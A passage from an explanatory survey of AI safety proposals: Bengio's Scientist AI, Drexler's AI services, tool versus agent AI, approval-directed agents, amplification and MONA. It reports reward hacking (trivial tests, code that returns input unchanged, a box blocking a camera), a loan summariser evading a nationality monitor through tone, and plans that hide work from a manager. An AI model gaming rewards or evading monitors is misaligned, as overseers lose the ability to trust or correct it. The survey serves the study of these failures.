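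Nobody has measured R_shell or C_bad, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would prove little, because if the true fraction were one in a billion, researchers would have to sample about a billion networks to expect a single example. A simpler result does not depend on the limit on enrichment. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so if that posterior is safe behind its guardrail, the Predictor will eventually be safe too. This result does not guarantee the safety of a network whose training stops early, as all real training does.

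### Objections and replies

A model may contain information that its answers leave out. In the standard illustration, a model predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes a diamond and puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, so the predicted footage looks as if the diamond were safe. The model may internally represent that the diamond is gone, but this doesn't appear in its output. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out *eliciting latent knowledge*.

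The Scientist AI has a variable named "the diamond is in the vault", so a user can ask about it directly. Bengio claims only a partial solution. The Predictor might answer "unknown" about something it could have worked out, but with enough data and computation, its confident answers should be right. That would be enough for a guardrail, which can block whatever the Predictor is unsure about. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge the network can't put into words might stay hidden.

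Bengio told an audience member that the hardest part of the programme might be keeping the meaning of the hidden variables from drifting. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" might come to mean "a guard would say that the diamond is in the vault". Bengio suggested checking the variables against an ordinary language model's output. That could catch many kinds of drift, but it would be a poor test for the kind in this example, because ordinary models are trained on what people say.

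Bengio and colleagues address the objection that an inner optimiser might form in the network. They reply that either its plans would appear in the Explainer's statements, where people could read them, or it would need many coordinated errors about harm, which are rare and raise the training error. The second part of this reply again depends on R_shell and C_bad being small, so it can't reassure anyone who doubts that they are.

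Exact Bayesian inference over every causal model of the world is far beyond any computer. Proponents reply that a rough approximation should make the Predictor less certain, so that the system withholds more answers, and that imprecision gives the network no incentive to steer events. I think they are right about steering, but their claim about uncertainty is weaker because neural networks can be confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove that overconfident answers become rare, but they assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people typically ask, which are unlikely to include questions about new ways of causing harm.

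There is also no finished algorithm for contextualising text. Bengio and colleagues give only the requirements it would have to meet and a conservative default, which is to treat most text as a communication act. This default helps against people who plant false claims online, because a planted claim is treated only as evidence that somebody made it, but it doesn't help against an attacker who fools the labelling program. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, Bengio said that honesty "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". For a large model, that means relabelling trillions of tokens. Bengio and colleagues also say that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, so LawZero would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

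Another objection is that passive data often can't separate causes from correlations. People who carry lighters get more lung cancer, and a dataset that never recorded who smoked might not show why. Bengio and colleagues answer that people or the scaffold can gather new information for the Predictor's context or a later dataset. The Predictor would still not learn from its own trial and error.

Rob Wiblin told Bengio in a 2026 interview that critics think the approach would be less sound in practice than on paper. They also think it might arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are advancing so fast and are so expensive to match. Using the Predictor only as a guardrail doesn't fully avoid the second problem, because it must understand an agent's code about as well as the agent does to judge whether the code contains a concealed attack. *AI Safety* treats the Scientist AI as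 one layer of protection among several and recommends adding independent checks, which would limit the damage if the Predictor were wrong.

### Progress up to late 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains no experiments. An experiment listed on LawZero's *Research* page tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, by switching off some activations (dropout) or adding random noise, and then asked it to identify that sentence. The models did this easily, often with perfect accuracy, and learned from examples in the prompt to distinguish dropout from noise.

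Developers have used dropout during training but not afterwards, so a model that can detect dropout might be able to detect when it is being trained. An inner optimiser that behaves well only until training ends would need a clue of this kind. The experiment makes that worry a little more concrete, but it doesn't test LawZero's alternative.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant, beginning with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. Bengio also believes that the Predictor can serve as the basis of a capable agent without losing its guarantees, but the published theorem doesn't cover this. Bengio and colleagues suggest a useful test that could come sooner, which is to fine-tune an existing language model on contextualised data with their objective and check whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. Such a model would already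 have learned to imitate people, so the test would also show how much of that imitation the new training can remove.

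## Narrow services, and whether they become agents when combined

In LawZero's design, a predictor answers questions and ordinary program code decides what to do with the answers. A much larger system could work similarly, with thousands of AI components that each do one job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI in this form could surpass people in every field without a single machine that pursues its own goals in the world.

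### General ability from many services

A *service*, in Drexler's sense, is a bounded task that a system performs with bounded resources, such as translating a document. The system takes in the text, returns a translation and stops. Good translation may require a deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, so a translation system could know far more about the world than any person, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. If developers train it for both quality and low computing cost, training penalises any calculation that serves another purpose. Drexler compares this to engineering, where a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers.

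A pool of services can be general even if no single service is. When the pool lacks a service that someone needs, other services build it. They interpret the request, suggest designs, write and test the new system, predict whether people would approve of what it does, and monitor it in use. Drexler calls such a pool *comprehensive AI services*. "Comprehensive" refers to the range of tasks the services can do, as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for a single system that can do nearly any intellectual task.

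AI development is itself one of these services. Drexler reasons that advances in AI will let people gradually automate any human task, including the tasks that make up AI research. Progress could then become very fast without any system rewriting its own code. A translation system, for example, stays fixed while people use it, and a separate development process produces its replacement. Makers of self-driving cars already work this way. They pool data from a whole fleet, train a new version centrally and can test it before any car runs it.

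Drexler proposes building AI without a utility function that ranks future states of the whole world. Developers may still use end-to-end reinforcement learning to train a component, as long as the component's task stays bounded.

### Whether the pool is one maximiser

Some AI safety researchers assumed that a system made of rational agents must itself behave like one rational agent. Drexler calls the case for this "extraordinarily weak". A service can satisfy the coherence theorems trivially, since a system that acts only once can't contradict itself. And there is no standard way to add up the preferences of several services. For example, suppose three services review plans A, B and C for a factory:

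| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost reviewer** | A | B | C |
| **Safety reviewer** | B | C | A |
| **Speed reviewer** | C | A | B |

Each reviewer's preferences are consistent. But if they vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by two to one. No assignment of numbers to the plans can reproduce those results, so the pool isn't maximising anything over the three plans. It still isn't powerless or neutral, because whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, and A wins if it is between B and C.

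Drexler thinks disagreement between services is useful. One can propose a plan while others look for its flaws, and a client who doubts one service can ask a competing one. He thinks developers can prevent collusion, partly because a component that computes a fixed function can't negotiate with another component or adapt to the other's purposes.

This shows that a pool of services need not be one maximiser but, as Drexler acknowledges, not that people will keep it that way. People can deliberately combine services into an agent, and agent-like behaviour might also emerge unintentionally from interactions between services. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects somebody to build general agents unless others stop them. He hopes that by then people will have superhuman services to help keep those agents under control.

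### Would separate services be good enough?

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agrees that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. His main objection is that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

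Many tasks don't split neatly into services. While writing his critique of Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. It isn't obvious which service would hold that impression, or how it would pass it to an essay-writing service. A network might develop its own internal modules, but Drexler's safety argument needs modules with known jobs. If any module counted as a service, so would each lobe of the human brain, and a combination of services could be as dangerous as any other agent. Ngo also points out that people use much the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it may be more efficient to build those faculties once.

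Drexler answers the general worry about splitting tasks with the example of engineering design. One service discusses the client's wishes, another turns them into specifications, and others generate, simulate and score candidate designs. Human organisations divide the work in roughly this way, and a single opaque system would still have to do all of it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a unified agent could avoid these tasks, but it is less convincing against end-to-end training, which can find a working structure that no engineer has to design or understand.

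Someone or something also has to decide which services to use for a new task. Ngo worries about a system trained to do this, because managing long projects takes broad knowledge and planning, and a manager with its own goal could use every other service to pursue it. He guesses that Drexler would build the manager from bounded services too. They would then disagree only about whether such a manager could compete.

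Ngo expects companies to take people out of the process as well. A company could save money by removing a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's advice, and might then simply tell its systems to maximise shareholder value. Drexler told Ngo that this would be dangerous, and considers it more relevant than other threats. In his report, Drexler nevertheless expects senior people to keep control of strategy. The need for speed may force the military to automate missile defence, but strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can offer people excellent options instead. That seems right for a board that has an afternoon to choose between five proposals, but it doesn't help much with the thousands of small decisions needed to carry out the chosen one.

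### Tools that only report

An earlier version of this dispute concerned single systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. Google Maps is better than people at planning routes, but it only displays the best route it finds, and the driver is free to ignore it. He described the general design as a short program:

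1. Work out what the user wants.
2. Predict the outcome of each possible action.
3. Score each outcome by how well it fits what the user wants.
4. Report the action with the highest score.

A tool becomes an agent if its last step is to execute the result of its calculation instead of reporting it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution, since they can nearly always separate it from the calculation. He put the chance of disaster from an all-powerful agent above 90 percent, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety.

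Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, objected that every step of the program involves a hard problem. No computer can try all possible actions, so the answer depends on how the system searches as well as on what the user wants. Reporting the answer is also difficult, because if the system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check by hand that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could require understandable reports, but the system would then have to model its reader and choose words for their effect on that reader's beliefs.

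Drexler later suggested that developers could limit manipulation by scoring an adviser on how well its plan turns out given that the client follows it. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if followed, and the client will follow it with probability 0.5 after an accurate description and 0.9 after a flattering one. If developers score the adviser by actual results, it averages 50 for accuracy and 90 for flattery. If they score it by results given that the client follows the plan, it gets 100 either way, so it gains nothing from flattery. Drexler warns that a competitive market may still favour whichever adviser people find most appealing.

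*Tools want to become agents* identifies a problem that would remain even if an AI's advice were accurate. When a user asks for the best plan given certain resources, the AI itself is usually an exceptionally useful resource, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out. The user can refuse, but must then accept a plan that scores lower.

Karnofsky became less confident in tools over the next few years. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. He had also expected transparency to be a main advantage of tools, but deep learning had made it much harder to see how a system reaches its answers. He still thought the approach had some potential.

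### Why agents might win anyway

Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders, because getting a person's approval isn't worth the trouble. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later made this into a general economic argument that people would rather have a system take them to their destination than give them excellent directions.

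The argument relies partly on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a ten-hour job consists of nine hours of work and one hour of human review. If an AI does the work 100 times faster than the person it replaces, the work takes about five minutes and the whole job about 65. Review rises from 10 percent of the total time to 92 percent. However fast the AI becomes, the job can't be done more than ten times faster than before unless the company cuts the review.

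Human review can also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, players at first chose most of the moves themselves. As the programs improved, players mostly chose between the programs' suggestions. Gwern reports that by around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Because chess has a clear winner, everyone could see when the human had become a liability. This is harder to judge when a reviewer's job is to catch rare disasters, since someone who catches one in ten years may look useless for most of that time.

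Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool. But developers get only the systems their training finds, and agents can be much harder to train. Gwern's second argument is that systems learn better when they can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial can need far fewer patients for the same precision if it assigns more of them to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate.

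Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a calculation, such as which parts of a sentence a network gives most weight to. Every leading language model does this, and it hardly amounts to pursuing an outcome in the world. A tool can make all of these choices without any power to act, but experiments require action. Karnofsky would let the tool recommend experiments and have people approve them, at least until a particular kind of experiment had proved safe. That is workable, but it puts a person back into the process, so Amdahl's law applies again.

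### One thousand plans

Suppose a company has a predictor with no goals at all. An employee wants to clear the support backlog by Friday and writes a short program. It lists 1,000 plans, asks the predictor how likely each is to succeed, and carries out the plan with the highest answer. In symbols, it chooses the plan that maximises

P(backlog cleared by Friday | plan)

The predictor has only answered 1,000 questions honestly, and the rest is a few lines of ordinary code, but together they maximise expected utility, with a utility of 1 if the backlog is gone and 0 if it isn't. If one plan is to close every ticket unread, it will probably score highest. If a manager might cancel the project, a plan that also keeps the manager from finding out will score higher than the same plan without that step.

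Choosing the highest of many estimates also favours plans that the predictor has overrated. If all 1,000 plans actually have a 50 percent chance of success and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the highest estimate will typically be about 82 percent. The company will believe this plan is excellent, although it is no more likely to succeed than the others.

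The same thing weakens safety checks. Suppose one plan in ten is harmful, and every harmful plan works better than every harmless one because it cuts corners. A second predictor catches 99 percent of the harmful plans. If the company picked one plan at random, the chance that it was harmful and passed the check would be 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 plans and independent errors, the chance that at least one harmful plan passes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent, and the program will choose a harmful plan if one passes. With only ten plans, the chance would be about 1 percent. So a check that works well on ordinary plans can fail badly when a program searches for the best plan that passes.

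Building the agent this way still has substantial advantages. Its goal is a line of text that anyone in the company can read, change or delete, unlike a goal hidden in a network's parameters. The predictor doesn't favour any plan, so it has no incentive to overstate a plan's chances. The company can put checks between the steps, such as a spending limit or a manager's approval, and can have the program stop after each step.

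None of this helps if the goal is wrong or if nobody can understand the winning plan. If the support staff write all the plans, the program can do nothing worse than their worst suggestion, but a computer search for plans has no such limit. The employee could also run the program every hour and have it save notes for its next run. The program would then keep working towards its goal for weeks, even though each part of it still does one small job and stops.

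### Agents built on LawZero's predictor

In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin that the Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated. He partly blamed his own presentations, which had focused on predictors without goals. LawZero's next step after the guardrail is to build an agent. Developers would ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then turn the answers into a policy.

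This resembles the program with 1,000 plans, with a safety condition added, and the choice of plan depends on how the policy combines the two goals. Suppose plan X has a 95 percent chance of achieving the user's goal and a 98 percent chance of being safe, while plan Y has chances of 80 and 99.9 percent. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of achieving both is 93 percent for X and 80 percent for Y. A policy that only maximised this combined chance would choose X, even though X is 20 times as likely as Y to cause harm. A separate limit on the chance of harm, such as 1 percent, would rule out X however useful it was.

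Bengio told Wiblin that modifying the training would extend the predictor's guarantees to the agent. A proof would have to account for selection, because an agent that compares many actions will tend to find the predictor's errors.

### What developers built

Drexler wrote in 2019 that "an efficient text-translation system will never plan a vehicle path". Today a single language model translates, writes code and plans journeys, and general models working as agents dominate the market. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says agents dominate because they make business sense and users want them. Even K2-Horizon's developers, who trained five specialist models, merged them into one, much as Ngo's argument about shared faculties would suggest.

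When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he accepted that one general technology could supply many services, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He also found it worrying that a model able to imitate any character could act out a power-hungry one. But he still knew of no persuasive reason to think that one powerful agent would be more valuable or safer than a team of systems with separate tasks. General models could make specialisation easier, since a developer can give such a model a narrow role with a prompt or a little extra training.

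Some of the original picture is still accurate. Developers still do most training centrally and then release a fixed model, and many products use several copies of a model, for example one to write code and another to review it. Those copies are poorer checks on each other than the independent services Drexler had in mind, because they share the same blind spots. The tool camp was also partly right, since pretraining on fixed text produced very broad abilities before developers did much to turn the models into agents.

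That order of events may not be reassuring. *llms as a planning overhang* argues that models which plan well but don't act will make later agents more dangerous, because those agents can use the models' plans from the start. It discusses restricting agents while promoting tools, but predicts that people will build agents anyway.

AI companies are also trying to automate AI research, as Drexler predicted, but they are using general agents. Bengio told Wiblin that using untrusted AI to design its successors is the "most crazy, dangerous bet" now under way. A development service is only as safe as the systems that provide it, because deceptive systems could make whatever they build deceptive too.

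### Regulating planners separately

If the market favours agents, the remaining option is to restrict some of them by law. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Bengio and three colleagues proposed separate rules for *long-term planning agents*, which they define as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those expected to serve a given goal better over a long period. They argue that nobody can safely test a sufficiently capable one. If it recognises the test, it can behave well until the test is over, and if the test gives it a real opportunity to do harm, the test itself is dangerous. They would therefore ban the development of such agents and control the resources needed to build them.

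Imitators of people would fall outside the rules, so regulators would need a way to tell the two apart. They could look at how developers trained a system or at how it chooses its actions, and these don't always give the same answer:

| | Training rewards long-run results | System picks plans by predicted results |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitator of support staff** | No | Not by design |
| **Route planner** | No | Yes, for one journey |
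| **Coding agent trained on day-long tasks** | Yes | Perhaps, inside the network |
| **Predictor with the 1,000-plan program** | No | Yes |

A rule based only on how a system was trained would miss the predictor with its program, and one based only on design might miss the coding agent, since nobody wrote a planning step into it. A workable rule would probably have to cover any system that meets either the training test or the design test, then exempt those with short horizons or little capability, such as the route planner. The cut-offs would be somewhat arbitrary. If the rule applied to tasks longer than a week, a developer could train on six-day tasks and hope that the skills carried over to longer ones. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat an imitator that learned from text written by a planning agent.

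Training is easier to police than what customers build with a trained model. The largest models need data centres that regulators can find, and developers keep records of what they reward. But the program that turns a predictor into a planner is a few lines long, and any customer could write it. To enforce a rule against such programs, regulators would probably need the company that hosts the predictor to watch for customers who ask the predictor to rate long lists of plans and then carry out the one with the highest rating.

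## Rewarding approved steps instead of final outcomes

Reinforcement learning can reward each step separately, based on whether an overseer thinks it is good, without letting the final outcome reinforce the steps that led to it. The system can still discover actions that nobody demonstrated, but it isn't rewarded for setting up a high score later.

### Taking the action the overseer would rate highest

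Paul Christiano's Arbital essay *Approval directed agents* describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this behaviour *approval-directed*. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

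Such an agent differs from one that maximises all the ratings it will ever get. Suppose a support agent has ten tasks left after the current one, and its overseer rates ordinary work 8 out of 10. The agent could also alter the rating form so that every later rating reads 10, an action the overseer would rate 0.

| | Rating of this action | Next ten ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work normally** | 8 | 80 | 88 |
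| **Alter the form** | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An agent that maximises the total alters the form. An approval-directed agent compares only the ratings in the first column, so it works normally. But it could alter the form too if the overseer rated the alteration afterwards, on the altered form, and the agent had learned to predict whatever the form recorded. Christiano expects that an agent which learns from ratings entered later wouldn't try to manipulate them, but he wouldn't use such an agent where the stakes are high.

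Small mistakes should also do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users. But Hugh's ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, Arthur takes the detour.

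Christiano's main worry is that Arthur might need internal goals to predict Hugh's ratings well. One remedy is to make the internal decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Christiano thinks the most important open question about the design is probably whether anyone can build a capable agent this way.

### Iterated amplification

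Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to raise the overseer's limit, which they call iterated amplification. It builds up training answers for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones and needs no external reward. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines a version based on imitation. If M is the model, Amp(M) is a person answering a question with M's help, and the trainers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M):

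1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. Trainers teach the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person takes on harder questions with the improved model's help.

If the person asks ten smaller questions each time, an answer after three rounds combines about 1,000 small pieces of work. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* argues that imitation can therefore go far beyond human ability, since the expert giving the demonstrations can use AI too. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour efficiently in algorithmic environments, but problems there are much easier to split up than, say, a question about economic policy.

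Errors can enter when the person splits the question badly, when a copy gives a wrong answer, or when the model imitates the result imperfectly. Suppose the person adds a mistake to 1 percent of answers, each answer depends on ten smaller ones, and the person overlooks a fraction m of the wrong ones. If the first model makes no mistakes on the easiest questions, the error rate after each round is roughly

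1% + 10m × (error rate after the previous round)

If the person overlooks 5 percent of the wrong answers, the error rate levels off at 2 percent. If the person overlooks 20 percent, the error rate rises from 1 percent to 3, 7 and then 15. So the person has to catch more than nine wrong answers in ten, and the questions get harder each round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds a check in which the person and the current model together inspect the new model as it changes.

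### From supervised processes to rewarded steps

The nonprofit research lab Ought (2022) argued more broadly for judging a system by how it works instead of what it achieves. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. An AI system that reviews medical studies could likewise follow steps that people can check, such as finding the trials, discarding those with a high risk of bias and summarising the rest.

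Ought gave two reasons for building AI this way. First, developers can't wait 30 years to find out whether a forecast or policy was good, so training on outcomes will favour tasks with quick results, such as persuading people in short conversations. Second, a system has no outcome measure to game if nobody scores it on outcomes.

Ought also saw that the approach might lose, because developers can nearly always improve a modular system on any one measure by training all its parts together for that measure. The parts then no longer have separate meanings. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. In 2022 Ought still thought process-based systems were ahead, because most software used little machine learning. Developers of the leading language models, at least, have since moved toward outcome-based training by making reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards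 a standard stage.

The term "process supervision" has changed its meaning, as David Lindner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Some people originally used it to mean training in which later results never reinforce earlier steps. Now it typically means rewarding each step but still training the model to maximise the sum of those rewards. A model trained this way learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, and it can earn that score through a hack the overseer doesn't notice.

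### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the original idea against the newer one. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and Lindner is one of its developers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action aₜ in situation sₜ that maximises the expected value of

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action that maximises

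rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is *myopic* because it ignores everything after step t, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. In practice the trainers cut each run into one-step episodes and apply the usual update, so each step has its own score instead of the single R that multiplies every step in end-to-end training.

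MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps are needed together to earn an undeserved score and neither is enough alone. In the first test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but had no instruction to check whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of tests passed, less a small penalty for length, and it counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. With invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

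| | Tests | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Varied tests** | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| **One trivial test, ten times** | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training rewards the test-writing step based on the total, so it favours the trivial test. MONA rewards that step based only on the first column, which slightly favours varied tests.

The real models behaved similarly. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem with ten copies of a test whose list was already sorted, and with code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Across ten random seeds, MONA earned less training reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that the agents never saw.

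Filan asked what would happen if the judge scored trivial and varied tests equally. Lindner replied that training would then favor neither kind, so which kind the model wrote would depend on its habits before training. Lindner thinks the judge probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher, as a human reviewer would, though the team didn't run a version that scored correctness alone. So part of MONA's success here may be due to the judge rewarding thoroughness more than it was instructed to.

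In the second test, a model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers set the correct answers to match the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70 percent of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that without triggering the monitor, and its decisions changed when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. It had learned to write more negative summaries for some applicants, for example by dwelling on missing credit records.

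In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still didn't mention it and instead conveyed it through the tone of the summary. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. An agent can hack the task by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. With PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. MONA training also removed the hack from an agent that always used it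 at the start. But the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which real overseers won't have.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed these percentages from the released data, then replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended and hacked behaviour. The best version never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

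Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to collude. The bidders explored collusion but never settled on it, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the project had not achieved the realistic demonstrations the team had hoped for.

### What MONA gives up

MONA can outperform imitation. Suppose an expert would choose an action worth 6 points, but another action would be worth 7 if the expert then took over. An imitator copies the expert's choice, while an agent trained with MONA picks the better action if approval is based on how well the expert would do from each new situation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with this kind of approval and perfect optimisation, MONA scores at least as well as the expert.

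Rewarding approved steps can keep an AI from learning good actions that its overseers don't recognise. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues say that learning it with MONA would have been difficult or impossible. Filan thinks this example is less damaging to MONA than it sounds, because commentators soon began to see the point of the move. Filan suggested training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur's level. This would cleanly test how much the method limits performance, because nobody disputes the score in Go.

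Lindner argues that judging ideas is easier than inventing them, and hopes that an agent trained on its overseers' judgements could become a much better researcher than they are. Students often bring Lindner excellent research proposals that Lindner can recognise as excellent but couldn't have come up with. For a day-long research task, trainers might stop the agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is good. Longer steps let the agent find better strategies but also leave more room for hacks within a step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo.

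Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. That advice looks weaker given Rogero's survey, which found that such fixes worked poorly.

### Persuasive steps and puzzling ones

MONA removes the incentive to influence later ratings, but an agent still gains by making its current action look better than it is. For example, MONA doesn't prevent a chatbot from flattering its user, because flattery takes only a single reply. Some agents in the programming test wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected output, which also takes only one step. The penalty for long code limited this.

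Bad steps can win approval even if the agent isn't trying to persuade anyone. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* describes an overseer who rates many strategies as good when some are bad. The agent has no reason to prefer the ones that are actually good and may pick a bad one arbitrarily.

Proponents answer that overseers can catch a one-step trick more easily than one spread over ten steps, because the agent has less chance to tamper with anything or to reach a situation that people don't understand. In Arbital's *In defense of maximization*, Christiano adds that other AI systems of similar ability can help the overseer, for instance by arguing for rival proposals. These answers are convincing for a step such as writing one function, which a reviewer can study for an hour, but weaker when a single action does the damage, such as sending a customer's records to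 a stranger.

If overseers can't understand a step at all, they should withhold approval, which makes the agent less capable but keeps it safe. The greater danger is approval given nearly at random. In Camera Dropbox, agents with very noisy approval hacked more than agents with no approval, although those with no approval needed to plan further ahead to solve the task. Proponents hope to improve overseers' judgement by giving them AI assistance, as in amplification, and more time to judge each step. Because approval is needed only during training, an overseer could commission a whole research project before rating one step.

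### When approval looks too far ahead

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that far-sighted approval could bring back the behaviour that myopic training was meant to remove. In his example, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining the finished book, which contains propaganda for AI. If the overseer falls for the propaganda, or notices only that the book will sell, the first paragraph gets a high rating and training reinforces the plan behind it.

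How much this matters depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge it |
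| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a betting market | The market may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works there |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

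One experiment on the loan task tested something close to the fourth option. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and its score served as the approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to that tone.

Filan concluded that overseers with middling foresight are the most dangerous. An overseer who can't see that a step leads to a high score won't reward it for that reason, and one who sees the whole path will reject a bad one. The danger is an overseer who foresees the high score but not how the agent will get it. Lindner agreed but expected this to be rare in a person who imagines a plan step by step, though a betting market could easily predict the score without the method. Lindner also distinguished between what the best possible agent would do under MONA and what training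 is likely to produce. Ngo's writer already has a long plan, while an ordinary agent would have to stumble on opening steps that look good by themselves.

This reply is reasonable as long as overseers judge the steps themselves, but companies have a commercial incentive to let them judge outcomes. If overseers often misjudge which sales emails will work, a company can make their ratings more accurate by letting them wait for the replies. Training will then favour any email that gets a good reply, including a dishonest one.

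## Limited optimisation around human behaviour

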